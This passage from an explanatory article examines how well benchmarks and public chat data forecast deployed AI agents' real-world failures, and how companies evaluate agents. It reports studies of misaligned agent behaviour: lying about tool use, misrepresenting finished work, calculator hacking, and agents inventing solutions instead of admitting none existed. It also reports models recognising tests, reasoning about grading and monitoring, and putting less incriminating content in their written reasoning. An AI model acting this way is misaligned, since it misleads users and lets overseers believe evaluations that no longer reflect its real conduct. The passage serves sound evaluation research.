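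Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, and 95% of their forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a daily misbehaviour from a yearly one. It would be too imprecise for planning staffing, since a forecast of ten failed tickets a day could mean anywhere from about one to about a hundred.

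WildChat has few conversations with tools or long tasks, and two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors were about 37 times larger for six categories connected with agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work. That figure is hard to reconcile with the average error they report across the eight misalignment categories, a factor of 3.6. Those eight include all six agent categories, so if the six had errors 37 times those of other categories, the average would have to be at least 28.

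The 37 may refer to absolute errors, which would be larger for these categories partly because they are more common. A second measure, based on the log-likelihood, also grows with how common the misbehaviour is. So the public data are probably worse for agents, as one would expect from what they contain, but how much worse is unclear. The replay also produced calculator hacking, one of the six, in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one.

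A company without past tickets could borrow another company's in the same way. The WildChat results suggest that borrowed conversations can show which problems are common, but that the company should replace them with its own as soon as it has some.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that can distinguish tests from real use may behave differently in the two, so its benchmark results may not carry over. To measure whether GPT-5.2 could make this distinction, Williams and colleagues showed complete records of GPT-5.2's work to a second copy of the model and asked whether each record came from a test. They also checked how often the model's reasoning mentioned how someone would grade or monitor it.

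| Source of the tasks | Judged to be a test | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| AIME, a mathematics contest | 99.9% | 1.5% |
| MonorepoBench, private coding tasks | 99.5% | 17% |
| SWE-Bench, public software-repair tasks | 100% | 29% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76% |

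The first column shows that ordinary benchmarks are easy to recognise, even private ones that the model is unlikely to have seen. The second copy mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The model may not have noticed these signs while working, and might not have acted differently if it had. On AIME, it almost never mentioned grading.

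The second column is more worrying for software benchmarks. But the real conversations are ordinary chats, and repairing software involves thinking about tests, so some of the gap between 0.12% and 29% probably comes from the type of work. Comparing SWE-Bench with real coding sessions would be fairer. The study also asked a model to rate, from 0 to 100, how much such reasoning affected the agent's decisions. The average was 9.5 for SWE-Bench and 73 for the reward-hacking tests.

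None of this measures the effect on task success, which could be positive or negative. An agent that thinks about hidden tests might write code that passes them without fixing the problem, so the benchmark would overstate its performance. An agent that suspects a test might also be more careful than it would be with a real customer. Low figures may become less reassuring with newer models, because OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra puts less incriminating information in its written reasoning than its predecessor did.

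The company could run the first check itself by mixing benchmark logs with real tickets and asking a model to separate them. If the model can, its reasons will show which signs of testing to remove from the benchmark. Customer names like "Test User 4" would be easy to replace first. To find out whether these signs affect the forecast, the company would have to run the same tasks with and without them and compare the success rates.

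### How companies evaluate their agents

Most companies with deployed agents don't have the inputs for a simulation like the one in the running example. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people working on 86 deployed or pilot systems between April and November 2025. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark and relied instead on live comparisons between versions, user feedback and monitoring. The other five had built one, four of them from material such as old test cases, logs and support tickets.

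Human checking was the most common method in the survey, at 74%, followed by language models acting as judges at 52% and fixed rules at 42%. Only 31 respondents answered this question, and many participants came through the researchers' own networks, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The interviews help explain why teams rely on people. Regulated fields have little public data, and one team spent months collecting and labelling its own. Another team adapts its agent so much for each client that no single benchmark would fit. Mistakes by an AI agent that handles insurance may only be discovered when a claim is refused or a patient's treatment is delayed.

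In the survey, 68% of these teams' systems take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, so a forecast for the whole system would have to include the human reviewers.

A smaller survey suggests that many companies would like better evidence. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 27 AI companies connected with a start-up accelerator. Seventeen had little confidence that an update to their product had made it better. Only three had a structured set of automated tests, and seven had no explicit evaluation criteria.

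### Tasks taken from companies

Lu and colleagues also built a benchmark from the work of seven companies. Its 94 tasks include screening job applicants, choosing the cheapest set of components for an order, and calculating visit dates for a clinical trial. They kept the vagueness and gaps in the companies' instructions because removing them would have made the tasks unrealistically easy. They tested 14 combinations of six models and four commercial agent products.

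The best combination of model and product, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, scored 64.4 out of 100. The same model scored 53.5 in Codex. GPT-5.2 scored 39.5 in Claude Code and 54.9 in GitHub Copilot, so the choice of product could matter as much as the choice of model. Stronger models have since replaced these, but the differences between kinds of work will probably outlast the scores. The best combination scored 83 on procurement and 36 on recruitment. Its overall score weights all six kinds of work equally, so it would be much too high as a forecast for recruitment.

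A score of 64 also isn't a success rate, because many tasks give partial credit. A report that covers two thirds of the required points may be useless to a customer. In one recruitment task, the agent has to pick six of 24 applicants, and the score depends on the overlap with the people the company actually interviewed. If the company also chose six, picking at random would score 25 on average. The best recruitment score of any combination was 39. To use such results in a simulation, an analyst would have to choose a score that counts as success for each task, then return to the individual runs.

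The published uncertainty is also too small. Lu and colleagues ran the best combination three times and give a 95% interval of 1.8 points either side of the average, but 1.8 points is only one standard deviation between runs. With three runs, a 95% interval for the average should be about 4.5 points either side, and that would still leave out the uncertainty from having only 94 tasks.

The records of failures may be more useful to a company than the scores. When a procurement task had no solution because its requirements conflicted, most responses invented one instead of saying that none existed. Agents also produced sound analyses in formats that the customer's software couldn't read. A service manager could add both problems to a set of test tickets, using a refund that two policies treat differently as an example of conflicting requirements.

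AlphaEval's tasks come from real businesses, but the agents did them in an isolated test environment. Lu and colleagues didn't compare the scores with how the same agents performed for the companies' customers, so it is unknown whether a more realistic benchmark gives a more accurate forecast.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have checked a benchmark-based forecast against an agent's later task success. Two recent papers come close in different ways. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, studied a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. Using 574 earlier runs of its benchmark, they found that 200 well-chosen questions, 38.5% of the full set, predicted the full benchmark's score with an average error of about one percentage point. They tested this on later runs, so it is a proper forecast, but of the benchmark score rather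 than users' success. If the full benchmark overstated users' success by ten points, the shorter version would overstate it by about as much.

Patel (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, argues that rankings from average scores don't carry over to new settings. He proposes judging a benchmark by its predictive validity, the correlation between its ranking of agents and their ranking in a setting it didn't cover. The paper proposes a pilot study but reports no results. A manager also couldn't use a rank correlation to estimate how many tickets will fail.

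The comparison would be fairly easy to make. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed already have people check a random sample of live results. A company that did the same would only have to write down its forecast first. With one exception in ten tickets, the running example's forecast is 870 successes in a thousand, with an input uncertainty of 42. Grading 200 random live tickets would add an uncertainty of about 24. A live success rate below about 77% would therefore be clear evidence of a problem with the forecast, but a shortfall of five points could be due to chance. Grading more tickets would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the ten benchmark tasks.
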